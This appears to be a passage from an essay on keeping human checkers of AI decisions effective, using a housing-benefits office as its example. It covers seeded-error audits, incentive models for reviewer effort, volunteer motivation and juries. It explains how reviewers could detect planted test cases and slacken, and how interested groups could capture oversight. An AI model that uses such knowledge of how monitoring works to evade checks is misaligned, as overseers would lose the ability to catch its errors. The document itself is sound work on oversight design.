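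The content of the seeded cases is harder to get right. As with practice exercises, mistakes that a caseworker invents may not resemble the AI's, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training an AI on human approval can make its errors look correct. The seeded cases should include files with something missing, because of the 100 errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the seven that every AI reviewer missed were all deletions.

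Caseworkers who expect more errors will also flag more sound decisions. With 190 real cases a day, each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds about two wrongly flagged decisions a day, or about ten for every real error. The office can track false alarms by including some cases it has verified as sound, and it can tell caseworkers when they flag one.

A seeded error could also affect a real case. A projected gun exists only on the screener's monitor, but a planted benefit decision could stop a real payment if it reached the live system. If caseworkers caught 70% of the seeded errors, they would approve three a day. The office should plant errors only in copies of closed cases, and its software should block those copies whatever the caseworker decides. At the end of each day, the office should confirm that every copy has been withdrawn, including from any records used to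 train the AI.

The opposite mistake is to treat a real error as a test. Caseworkers should flag anything that looks wrong even if they suspect it was planted, and the office should treat every flag as real until the software identifies the case as seeded.

The office should tell caseworkers that it plants errors, roughly how often, and what happens to their scores, but not which cases have planted errors. Telling them this is unlikely to defeat the purpose, since planted errors seem to work by making people expect errors more often. Before reusing families' files, the office must also get permission or change the files enough that nobody can identify the family. It can decide separately whether to pay bonuses for finding planted errors.

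Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so planted errors probably overstate how many real errors people catch. Permanent seeding reduces this problem because any case might be a test, which gives people the same reason to look at all of them. But the measured detection rate holds only while the seeding continues, so an office that stops planting errors to save money can't assume its caseworkers will keep catching real ones at the same rate.

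## Paying for effort when the AI is nearly always right

An office that plants errors can also pay people to find them. Paying for correct decisions would be simpler, but it barely rewards careful work when the AI is nearly always right, because the employer can't see how closely a caseworker reads a file, and careful and careless caseworkers get almost the same results. If the AI errs in one case in 1,000, a caseworker who approves everything unread has a 37% chance of getting 1,000 cases in a row right, while one who catches half the AI's errors has a 61% chance.

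In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people checking AI rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Even if people and AI would do best together, a firm may delay adopting better AI, let the AI work unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

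### Why paying for accuracy becomes so expensive

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of this result. Their model uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the AI's answer to an item is wrong.
- e is the overseer's effort, from 0 (submitting the AI's answer unread) to 1.
- q(e) is the chance that the overseer catches and corrects an error at that effort.
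- c(e) is what the effort costs the overseer in time and trouble.
- W is the payment for the item, which can't be less than zero.
- μ(W) is how much the overseer values that payment.

The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs, which happens with probability p, and the overseer misses the error, which happens with probability 1 − q(e). The answer is therefore right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The overseer knows p and the pay rule, and chooses the effort e that maximizes the expected value of μ(W) − c(e).

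In a simple version, effort e catches a share e of the errors and costs the overseer e²/2, and the overseer values every dollar equally. Suppose the AI gets an item wrong with probability p, and the employer pays a reward R for each correct item. The expected pay per item is R(1 − p + pe), so extra effort raises pay at a rate of Rp and raises the cost at a rate of e. The overseer therefore stops at e = Rp, and an employer who wants half the errors caught has to set R at 0.5/p.

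| AI's error rate (p) | Correct items per 1,000 with no effort | Correct items per 1,000 with half the errors caught | Reward needed per correct item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 950 | 5 |
| 1% | 990 | 995 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999.5 | 500 |

The effort costs the overseer only 0.125 per item in every row. The reward has to be so large because the overseer collects it on nearly every item without any effort. Yin and colleagues prove that the same happens with any pay that rises linearly with accuracy, if the overseer is risk-neutral. To sustain a given level of effort, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

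Checking only a random sample of items doesn't help, because the reward on each checked item has to rise to make up for the unchecked ones. Adding ordinary questions with known answers doesn't help either, because the AI gets nearly all of those right too.

A second theorem covers every other way of basing pay on accuracy, including bonuses for a high overall score and pay for agreeing with colleagues. The expected payment must be worth at least C × log(1/p) to the overseer, where C depends on the effort wanted. This minimum grows much more slowly than 1/p, only tripling as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, but it still has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

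The proof of this second theorem requires one pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by changing the rule as the AI improves. Suppose the AI gets one item in 1,000 wrong, and the employer pays 824 if a batch of 1,000 items is entirely correct and nothing otherwise. The overseer in the simple model would again catch half the errors, and the expected pay would be about 0.5 per item instead of 500.

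But to find out whether all 1,000 items were correct, the employer would have to pay someone else to check them again. The bonus would also depend heavily on luck. An overseer who read nothing would still receive it 37% of the time, and one who caught half the errors would miss out 39% of the time.

### Why fines don't solve the problem

The high cost also depends on assuming that pay can't go below zero. With an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of 500 for each wrong item would motivate the overseer as much as a reward of 500 for each correct one. The overseer would expect to lose 0.25 per item in fines and 0.125 in effort, so a fixed payment of 0.375 would cover both. After subtracting the fines, the employer would pay only 0.125 per item on average.

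However, each fine would equal the fixed pay for more than 1,300 items, and someone who caught half the errors would still be fined once every 2,000 items on average. Few people could afford that, and those who could might hide mistakes or refuse the job.

### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying for seeded errors, which they call sentinel tasks. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random share ρ of items and pays a bonus b for each of these errors the overseer corrects. In the simple model, the overseer chooses effort e = ρb. With 5% seeded errors and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 and the overseer catches half the errors. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 per item, regardless of how often the AI makes real errors.

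Suppose that reading a case with full care costs a caseworker the equivalent of $20 in time and trouble. In the larger housing office, ten caseworkers review 200 cases a day. To reward accuracy at an error rate of 0.1%, the office would have to pay $20,000 for every correct decision. To reward catching seeded errors, it would have to pay $400 for each one caught. If it seeded ten errors a day and the caseworkers caught half, it would pay $2,000 a day, or $200 per caseworker, which could replace part of their ordinary wage.

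The scheme relies on seeded cases looking like real ones. Suppose caseworkers learn to recognize half of the seeded cases without effort. They can then collect those bonuses without reading the other cases closely, and their effort on those other cases falls to about 0.26. Their score on seeded errors would rise from 50% to about 63% while the share of real errors they catch would fall from 50% to about 26%, so a rising score might be a warning sign.

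The model also leaves out false alarms. In a yes-or-no task, a caseworker who flagged every case without reading any would earn 0.5 per item. That is twice what someone would earn by reading carefully enough to catch half the errors. The office can prevent this by deducting from a caseworker's bonuses for each flagged case that is verified as sound.

The size of the deduction affects how readily people flag cases. Suppose verified sound cases are as common as seeded errors, and a caseworker with a d′ of 1.645 can catch half the errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound cases. If the deduction equals the bonus, the caseworker would earn nothing by flagging everything, but would earn the most by flagging readily enough to get about 21% of sound cases wrong. Keeping that rate at 5% would require a deduction nearly four times the bonus.

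Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated people who behave as the model assumes. An experiment on a different kind of bonus suggests that the effects on real people are more mixed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses adjusted to the situation improved how well people and AI performed together. But the bonuses also made the work more mentally demanding, so people completed fewer tasks. People also sometimes relied less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were. An office that introduces bonuses should therefore also track how many cases people finish and how often they overrule a correct AI.

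### When a check is worth paying for

Seeded errors keep the cost per case from rising as the AI improves, but the cost per real error caught still rises. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 50 real errors a year would reach the housing office. It would spend $500,000 a year on bonuses to catch about half of them, or roughly $20,000 per error caught. If the AI became ten times more reliable, that cost would rise to about $200,000. These figures assume that caseworkers would catch nothing without the bonus. If they would catch some errors anyway, each additional catch would cost more.

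*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates when checking stops being worthwhile. In one example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Fixing it takes ten minutes, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Below that rate, even a reviewer who bears the full consequences of missed errors should stop checking, so an overseer who stops isn't always shirking.

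But overseers usually bear only part of the loss from a missed error. If a reviewer lost 60 minutes to a missed error instead of 600, checking would be worthwhile for them only at error rates above 10%. Between 0.85% and 10%, the organization would benefit from checks that the reviewer has no reason to make, so extra pay could help. Below 0.85%, the extra pay would not be worthwhile for the organization unless errors are unusually harmful. If an error does 1,000 hours' worth of damage, the threshold falls to about 0.008%, so checking would still be worthwhile at the housing office's error rate of 0.1%.

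An organization also needs evidence that the AI's error rate is low enough before it stops checking the AI's outputs. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident the rate is below 0.85%, the organization must check 352 outputs and find no errors. Someone has to make those checks carefully, and more harmful errors require far more of them.

Reviewers who overestimate the AI check too little, even if they bear all the losses from errors. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Qi and Wang (2026) find in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* that when people overestimate the AI, improving it can lower the combined performance of people and AI. Underestimating the AI wastes effort, but in their model combined performance still rises as the AI improves.

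Lijo tested the prediction about overconfidence on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told that the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. People may behave differently, but an office can cheaply tell its caseworkers the AI's measured error rate and update it when the AI changes.

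### Whether worse AI keeps people working

A firm that chooses a less reliable AI is hoping people will work harder. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua tested whether they do by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The recruiters decided from each résumé whether the applicant's math ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from data on people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell’Acqua knew the correct answers.

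Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They received their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. After 12 practice applications, they judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The results below leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

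| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate one. Their decisions were correct one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance. They also did better on a ten-point score that took their confidence into account, though that result was borderline significant. The evidence that the worse AI made people work harder is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led to better decisions.

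Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done better by accepting its advice, since their changes lowered accuracy to 74%. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, the instructions said the company was "very pleased" with the better AI's candidates but only "pleased" with the other's. This wording might have caused the difference in effort. Collins expects the finding on time and effort to hold up better than the one on accuracy.

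The experiment did not vary the bonus, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would have kept users of the better AI working. Even the better AI was wrong in 15% of cases, so the results also show little about how people behave when errors are rare.

Making an AI worse on purpose is a bad idea when it is already very reliable. If an office replaced an AI that errs once in 1,000 cases with one that errs once in 100, its caseworkers would have to catch 90% of the errors just to match the better AI with nobody checking it. Seeded errors can give people the same reason to check without putting any more families at risk.

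### Giving people the decision

In a 2020 model, Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans proposed another way to motivate people, which is to give them the final say. As Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) explains, people work harder to gather information when they can act on it, and they have less reason to gather it if the AI can overrule them. An organization may therefore do better by letting a person decide even when the AI would make the better decision.

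The model describes four arrangements:

| | Who decides | What happens to human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement AI | AI | The AI is good enough that the organization doesn't need any |
| Unreliable AI | AI | The AI errs often enough that people keep correcting it |
| Augmentation AI | Person | Good advice helps without removing the reason to think |
| Antagonistic AI | Person | The AI's advice conflicts with what the person wants, so the person works to justify a different decision |

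Antagonistic AI shows a weakness of motivating people by giving them authority. Athey gives the example of hiring managers who prefer applicants like themselves. An unbiased AI might prompt them to read every application, but they would look for reasons to hire the people they already favored. Letting the AI overrule them would reduce the bias but also their motivation. Authority encourages people to pursue their own aims, so it works best when those aims match the organization's.

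Authority may also not be enough when the AI nearly always gives the right answer. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse dangerous commands but approved most of them. A caseworker with the final say could likewise save effort by accepting the AI's answer. Authority is more likely to motivate someone who has to decide the whole case than someone who only has to approve a finished decision.

Deciding every case this way would give up much of the AI's accuracy, so an office has to choose carefully which cases to decide like this. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The best policy they identified lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with its predictions. Showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing beyond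 this division of work.

This division also makes effort far cheaper. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and the office pays for accuracy as in the simple model. If the errors could be anywhere, the office must pay 50 per correct case, or about 49,750 in total, to get people to catch half of them. If all ten are among 40 cases that the AI marks as uncertain, the error rate in those cases is 25%. The same result then takes only 2 per correct case, or 70 in total.

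Bastani and Cachon similarly recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. But the office would still need to plant errors or audit a random sample to keep people looking for the errors an AI makes when it is confident.

The housing office would probably do best to give caseworkers full authority over the household cases the AI is uncertain about, and to pay them for catching seeded errors among the AI's confident decisions that are serious enough to need a check. The office has no good reason to make the AI less accurate.

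### When overseers don't need the money

These models assume that overseers want the pay. Many do today, partly because they depend on wages. But if human labor loses its economic value, people might live on public payments or a share of the wealth that AI produces, and some might be comfortable without ever working.

Economists usually assume *diminishing marginal utility*, meaning that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. Yin and colleagues allow for this in μ. In their simple model, effort equals ρ × μ(b), so an overseer who values the bonus less puts in less effort.

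A common assumption is that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. Someone with ten times the income of the housing office's caseworkers would then value the $400 bonus about a tenth as much and catch around 5% of the errors instead of 50%. Restoring the original effort would take a bonus of about $4,000 per seeded error caught, which would raise the office's annual bill from $500,000 to $5 million.

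This is an inference from the model, since none of these studies tested bonuses on people who didn't need to earn money. The value of money may fall more slowly or quickly than this example assumes, and people with more free time might mind careful reading less. The bonus needed would depend on how rich people are and not on how rarely the AI errs, so a comfortable income wouldn't bring back the unlimited costs of paying for accuracy.

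The loss of other jobs could also make employers less willing to pay for careful work. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026), Fahn, Li and Sun model an AI that makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier. Employers then have to pay people more to make the extra effort. Suppose that careful work always succeeds, careless work fails 10% of the time, and being careful costs the worker the equivalent of $20 in extra effort. Careful work is then worthwhile for the worker only if success pays at least $20 ÷ 0.1, or $200. If AI widens the difference in effort to $30, the minimum rises to $300.

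Employers may respond by offering jobs that require little effort and pay little. In the model, they are more likely to keep demanding jobs when workers have good alternatives, because they must pay well anyway and can tie that pay to results. The pressure to pay well would weaken if no other employer needed people. A universal income wouldn't restore it, because people would receive it whether or not they took the job.

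An oversight body can start measuring how much its bonuses improve error detection while its staff still depend on their wages. For example, it could randomly vary the bonus for catching seeded errors from month to month and compare how many errors people catch. If larger bonuses make little difference to people who already have other income, it will have to rely more on interest or a sense of duty, which payment may weaken.

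## Relying on volunteers and a sense of civic duty

Many people already do careful work without pay, such as crewing lifeboats, correcting encyclopedia articles and maintaining free software that companies depend on. If wages no longer drew people into oversight, the housing office could try to recruit volunteers like these. It would need to know why volunteers sign up and stay, and whether a small payment would help.

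### Why people volunteer and why they stay

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, distinguishes *intrinsic motivation* (doing something because it is interesting or valued in itself) from doing something for a reward. According to the theory, people stay motivated when an activity meets three needs: autonomy (the sense of having chosen what one does), competence (the sense of being good at it), and relatedness (the sense of belonging with the people involved). Someone who spends all day alone approving an AI's decisions, and never learns which approvals were wrong, gets little of all three.

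Volunteers also have more specific motives. In *Understanding and Assessing the Motivations of Volunteers*, Clary, Snyder and colleagues describe six and test a questionnaire about them on 467 volunteers in Minneapolis and St. Paul. The last column below is a guess at what the housing office could offer.

| Motive | What the volunteer gets | What AI oversight could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Values | A way to act on concern for others | Protecting families from wrong decisions |
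| Understanding | Learning, and using skills that would otherwise go unpracticed | Hard cases, and knowledge of how AI fails |
| Social | Time with friends and the approval of others | Reviewing and training as a team |
| Career | Preparation for paid work | Very little, if there are few jobs |
| Protective | Relief from guilt or personal problems | Perhaps some relief from guilt about being better off |
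| Enhancement | Personal growth and self-esteem | A qualification that is hard to earn |

In further studies, Clary and colleagues found that recruiting messages were more persuasive when they appealed to a person's own motives. Volunteers were also more satisfied, and more inclined to continue, when the work served those motives. An office should therefore ask recruits why they came and try to give them work that fits their reasons.

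Wanting to help at the start doesn't keep volunteers for long. Forner, Holtrop and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of turnover amongst volunteers*, combined 117 studies covering 55,335 volunteers. People were less likely to leave, or to say they would, if they were satisfied with the work (a correlation of −0.58), felt supported by the organization (−0.61) and got on well with their leader (−0.55). In a guide for Australian organizations, *The great (volunteer) resignation* (2022), Forner and colleagues recommend giving volunteers a say in how they work, preventing burnout and making sure they feel productive. Volunteers who sit around waiting to contribute tend to become dissatisfied and leave. AI oversight could lose volunteers in the same way, because most reviews turn up nothing.

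Most of this research relies on what volunteers say they intend to do. Holtrop, Soo and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring Volunteer Turnover Reasons, Intentions, and Behavior* that only three of the 117 studies recorded who actually left. They asked 252 emergency-service volunteers and 2,235 Scout volunteers in Australia why they might quit. Volunteers were more likely than employees to mention poor communication and feeling excluded. But the Scout volunteers' reasons explained little about which of them had left a year later.

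An office should therefore track attendance rather than rely on surveys. Forner and colleagues suggest counting a volunteer as gone after a year's absence, but a year is too long for an overseer whose skill may be fading.

People's reasons for staying may also change over time. Hyde, Dunn and colleagues surveyed 340 occasional volunteers. Enjoyment and other people's expectations helped predict whether first-timers would stay, while commitment mattered more for those who had volunteered on and off for two to four years. Switchboard's *Evidence Summary Volunteer Recruitment and Retention* (2025) links training to a stronger intention to continue, so the practice that overseers need might also keep some of them from leaving.

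### What payment does to motivation

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors might reduce the supply of blood. Researchers call this effect *crowding out*, in which a payment or penalty weakens a moral or intrinsic motive.

*Pay Enough – Or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes an early experiment by Deci that set the pattern for later research. Students played with a puzzle in three sessions. In the second, Deci paid one group for solving it. In the third, when he paid no one, that group spent less time on the puzzle than students he had never paid.

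*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of this kind. Rewards for doing a task, finishing it or doing it well reduced how much people chose to do it afterwards, by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively. Positive feedback increased it.

Cameron, Banko and Pierce, in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, dispute that rewards harm motivation so generally. They found harm mainly when people already enjoyed the task and were promised a material reward that had little to do with how well they did. On dull tasks, rewards increased motivation. Checking an AI that is nearly always right may be dull enough for payment to help.

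These experiments mostly measured what people did after the rewards stopped, but an office that keeps paying also needs to know how people work while the rewards continue. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) reviewed 40 years of research and found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not people also received incentives. Intrinsic motivation predicted quality better than incentives did, while incentives were better at predicting quantity. A bonus might therefore lead people to close more files without reading them more carefully, unless it rewards something that requires careful reading, such as catching seeded errors.

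**Small payments.** Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 University of Haifa students a 50-question test. Every student received 60 shekels, about $17, for taking part. On average, those offered nothing more got 28.4 answers right. Those offered an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer, about three US cents, got 23.1 right, and those offered one or three shekels got about 34 right.

In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students went door to door collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs promised 1% of the takings collected 154, and pairs promised 10% collected 219.

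The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Even if small payments made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps as large as those between the unpaid and the badly paid nearly one time in ten. Much of the gap on the test also came from students who barely tried. Eleven of the 40 badly paid students got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 who were offered nothing extra.

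Managers may not anticipate the problem. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to choose whether a test-taker should get the tiny payment. These students' own earnings depended on the test-taker's score, and the payment would come out of those earnings. Even so, 46 chose to pay.

**Fines.** In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied day-care centers in Haifa where parents sometimes came late to collect their children. They counted late parents for four weeks, then had some of the centers charge a fine for the next twelve. More parents came late at those centers, and the number did not fall when the fine ended. Parents may have come to see lateness as something they could buy. Volunteers fined for missing shifts could likewise feel free to miss them. The result may not hold everywhere, since respondents to later online surveys about the same situation said a fine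 would make them more punctual.

In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. About 51% said yes. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, the share fell to about 25%. The size of the offer made no significant difference, which doesn't fit the advice to pay either generously or not at all. But the offers were hypothetical, and the survey recorded only what people said they would do.

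**Giving blood.** The economists Mellström and Johannesson later tested Titmuss's claim about blood in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*. They offered 262 Swedish students the health examination that new donors must pass. Some got no payment, some got 50 kronor (about $7), and some could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

| Share who agreed | No payment | Payment | Payment or charity |
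|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |

The differences among all students could easily be due to chance. The drop among women was statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned to compare women with men, and a comparison chosen after seeing the results is more likely to mislead. About a third of the men agreed in every group.

The economist Mario Macis and two colleagues, however, reviewed field studies of actual blood donations in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. Of the 19 rewards tested, 18 increased donations. The rewards ranged from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, and more valuable rewards had larger effects. Where researchers could check, the blood was no less safe. The one reward that failed was a free cholesterol test, although donors in earlier surveys had said they wanted one. Answers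 to hypothetical questions poorly predicted what donors did, which is a reason to give the Swiss survey less weight.

Macis suggests that donors saw these rewards as tokens of thanks rather than payment. Blood drives also usually gave them to anyone who turned up, even people who could not donate. But Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) describes research in which people who received a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to donate again.

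### Choosing rewards for volunteer overseers

Payment seems most likely to do harm when it is small, comes in return for each act, and goes to people who would have acted anyway. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, predicted that crowding out would be more common among people who are already motivated. In a 1973 experiment that Macis describes, an offer of payment attracted new blood donors but put off previous ones. Macis warns that the researcher mentioned payment while recruiting, which may have affected who took part. However, the field studies show that established donors can respond well to rewards.

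At the housing office, a $400 bonus for each seeded error caught is unlikely to insult anyone, but a $2 bonus for volunteers might be worse than no bonus. If the office can't afford to pay properly, it has several safer choices. It can tell volunteers which errors they caught and what would have happened to the family otherwise. It can cover their travel costs, give a modest gift to everyone who completes a training day, or let each volunteer choose a charity to receive a fixed sum.

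The office should start with these and add money only after a trial in which it pays a random selection of volunteers and compares their work with that of the others. The trial should be small because any harm may outlast it, as in Haifa, where the parents did not go back to their old habits when the fine ended.

### What automation does to volunteer checkers

Wikipedia has long relied on volunteers and software together. On the English-language site, a program called ClueBot NG removes obvious vandalism within seconds, and volunteer patrollers deal with much of the rest. In the first half of 2011, the program broke down four times, for days or weeks each. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that people and other programs still removed bad edits eventually during these outages, but the edits took almost twice as long to disappear.

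This was a real outage of the kind Gan and Gan simulated, and the volunteers coped. However, they had stayed in practice by dealing with the vandalism the program missed, and vandalism is easier to spot than a wrong benefit decision.

Automation that saves current volunteers time can also make new ones harder to keep, as seems to have happened on Wikipedia. The number of active editors there began to fall after 2007. Halfaker and colleagues traced much of the decline to newcomers leaving early, and partly blamed the semi-automatic tools that experienced editors used to reject contributions quickly.

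AI has also made it easy to send volunteers work that takes a long time to check. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer program curl, said in 2025 that only about one in 20 of the security reports it received described a real flaw. Many senders had passed on AI output without checking it. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for real flaws, to remove the incentive to send junk. The rewards had attracted reports that used up the checkers' time, though they had not spoiled the checkers' motives. Someone will still have to read the reports even if better AI improves them.

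Volunteers have little reason to keep looking for problems if they can't act on what they find. English Wikipedia's editors had the authority to adopt a rule in August 2025 that lets administrators quickly delete a page if an AI plainly wrote it and nobody reviewed the text. Volunteer moderators at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had less authority. In 2023, the company told them to stop removing most answers they believed to be AI-made, and many went on strike for about two months.

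### The experiment with empty photographs

An experiment on the website Snapshot Serengeti suggests that volunteers might review fewer cases overall if an office tried to save them time by sending only the cases most likely to contain an error. Visitors to the site identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. About 70% of the photographs are blank, because waving grass can trigger the cameras. According to Zooniverse's *No animals present* (2016), the project's staff were trying to remove the blanks to save people time when they noticed that people who saw fewer blanks seemed to classify fewer photographs in total.

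Alex Bowyer, a researcher there, tested this in July 2015 and reported the results in the MICO Project's *Blank and non-blank images in Snapshot Serengeti*. The site randomly assigned 1,882 people to see different shares of blanks, and Bowyer analyzed 1,506 of their sessions. Average session length rose as the share of blanks increased from 0% to 80%. Sessions with no blanks were significantly shorter than those with 80%, or with the usual mix of about 71%. Session lengths did not differ significantly among the groups that saw 40% or more blanks.

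Bowyer compares the effect to gambling, in which rare and unpredictable wins keep people playing. One volunteer described the work as "panning for gold". The blanks may also have given people a rest between difficult photographs.

The analysis has some weaknesses. Many people contributed several sessions, so the sessions were not independent. People who left early had also often seen a different share of blanks than Bowyer intended. Longer sessions are not necessarily more accurate, either. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the mix that keeps volunteers longest may also make them miss more.

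Even at 80% blanks, one photograph in five showed an animal. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, a volunteer who reviews 20 cases a week will see about one real error a year. Nobody knows whether volunteers would still enjoy the search when finds are that rare. If 5% of the cases contained seeded errors, the volunteer would see about one a week, which is closer to the rate Bowyer tested but still far lower. The office would have to admit that most finds are planted, and some volunteers may feel that catching a planted error helps nobody.

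### What keeps lifeboat and fire crews ready

Volunteer emergency crews come closest to what AI oversight needs, because they train at length for rare events. Most lifeboat crew members in Britain and Ireland are volunteers who live or work near their station. Holtrop and colleagues report that volunteer firefighters in the Netherlands train intensively for two years before they are fully ready for call-outs.

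Emergency volunteers in thinly populated areas stay partly because they know their community would have no local service without them. This can keep people who would prefer to leave, so even when the number of volunteers is steady, some may be tired and reluctant.

AI oversight lacks some of these supports, but an office could build others:

| What holds a crew together | Its counterpart in AI oversight |
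|---|---|
| Neighbors depend on the crew | Present if volunteers check decisions about their own town, and absent if they check anonymous files from elsewhere |
| The crew drills together | Easy to copy, with seeded cases and rehearsed outages |
| People can see a rescue | Mostly missing, because a family whose benefit nobody wrongly stopped may never know |
| No one else will come | Weak while an automated checker also reviews each case |

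The missing rescue is the hardest of these to replace. The office could ask families for permission to tell volunteers how a corrected case turned out, but even the larger office would have at most about 50 of these stories a year to share among all its volunteers.

Drills could supply more of the motivation, since people can enjoy being good at something together even in a year without an emergency. Crews have less freedom during an emergency than in the rest of their work. Forner and colleagues advise letting them run the unit's daily life and explaining the reasons for strict procedures. Volunteer overseers could likewise run their own training and shifts while following fixed rules on each case.

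### Where volunteering falls short

The first difficulty is time. A volunteer who gives four hours a week for 50 weeks gives 200 hours a year, less than the 253 hours in the practice schedule set out earlier for a caseworker, and so could spend the whole year practicing without reviewing a case. People without jobs might give ten hours a week, or 500 a year, which would leave 247 for reviewing. The larger housing office needs about 20,000 hours of reviewing a year, the full working time of its ten caseworkers, so it would need about 80 volunteers giving ten hours a week.

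If a fifth of the volunteers left each year, the office would have to train 16 newcomers. If each newcomer worked through 325 practice cases of two hours each, training would take more than 10,000 hours a year. The practice and training figures are rough, but they suggest that volunteers suit oversight best when each person learns one narrow kind of case and stays for years.

The supply of volunteers is not guaranteed either. Holtrop and colleagues report that the share of Australian adults who volunteer through organizations fell from 36% in 2010 to 27% in 2022. People with more free time might volunteer more, but this is untested. Volunteers would also choose work that interests them, so there might be a waiting list for checking medical AI and nobody for checking parking fines. There might also be plenty of volunteers on weekday evenings and none when the checker fails on a holiday. The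 office needs a small paid staff to fill such gaps, who could also support the volunteers.

The most committed people are the most likely to burn out, because they take the shifts that others leave empty. The office can limit hours and watch for people who suddenly raise more false alarms or miss more errors.

Volunteers also differ from the public they serve. In the group that Clary and colleagues surveyed, 60% had at least an undergraduate degree. Educated volunteers may be good at reading files but know little about how families on benefits live. They could mistake an ordinary arrangement between relatives for fraud. Calling people up by lot would bring in a wider mix.

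The most serious risk is that people with an interest in the outcome volunteer in order to control it. A small group of administrators dominated the Croatian-language Wikipedia for about a decade and slanted its history articles toward nationalism. At the housing office, landlords might volunteer to check decisions about rent, or a campaign group might try to get every refusal overturned. An AI company could encourage its admirers to sign up to oversee its products.

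The office can make capture harder by assigning cases at random, limiting how long anyone serves and giving volunteers no say in appointments. It can also plant some errors that wrongly deny a benefit and others that wrongly grant one. A volunteer who catches 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second may be skilled at reading files but is applying that skill mainly to wrongful denials.

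## Calling people up by lot, as juries do

A court calls jurors up for days or weeks to hear one case, so it doesn't have to keep them motivated for years. A group chosen by lot is also harder for landlords or campaigners to take over than a group of volunteers. An oversight body could call people up in the same way, but it would need to know what makes jurors do the work and which decisions they can handle.

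### What makes jurors do the work

Trials combine several features that could motivate jurors, so the effect of each one is partly guesswork:

| Feature | How it may help |
|---|---|
| Summons | Brings in people who would never volunteer |
| Pay | Lets people who can't afford to lose a day's income take part |
| Seclusion from other tasks | Means that a juror who has to stay in the room saves little by not listening |
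| Opposing sides | Gives someone a reason to look for the weak points in each argument |
| Deliberation | Makes jurors explain their votes to one another |
| Binding verdict | Means that the jurors' effort affects what happens to someone |

American courts often pay jurors little and deny them aids that improve their understanding and attention. *Preserving the Future of Juries and Jury Trials*, a 2025 article, puts average pay for the first day at $16.61. The judges and lawyers involved considered most trials moderately complex, yet jurors could not take notes in 32% of trials, had no written instructions while deliberating in 38%, and could submit questions for witnesses in only 16%.

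### Whether people answer a summons

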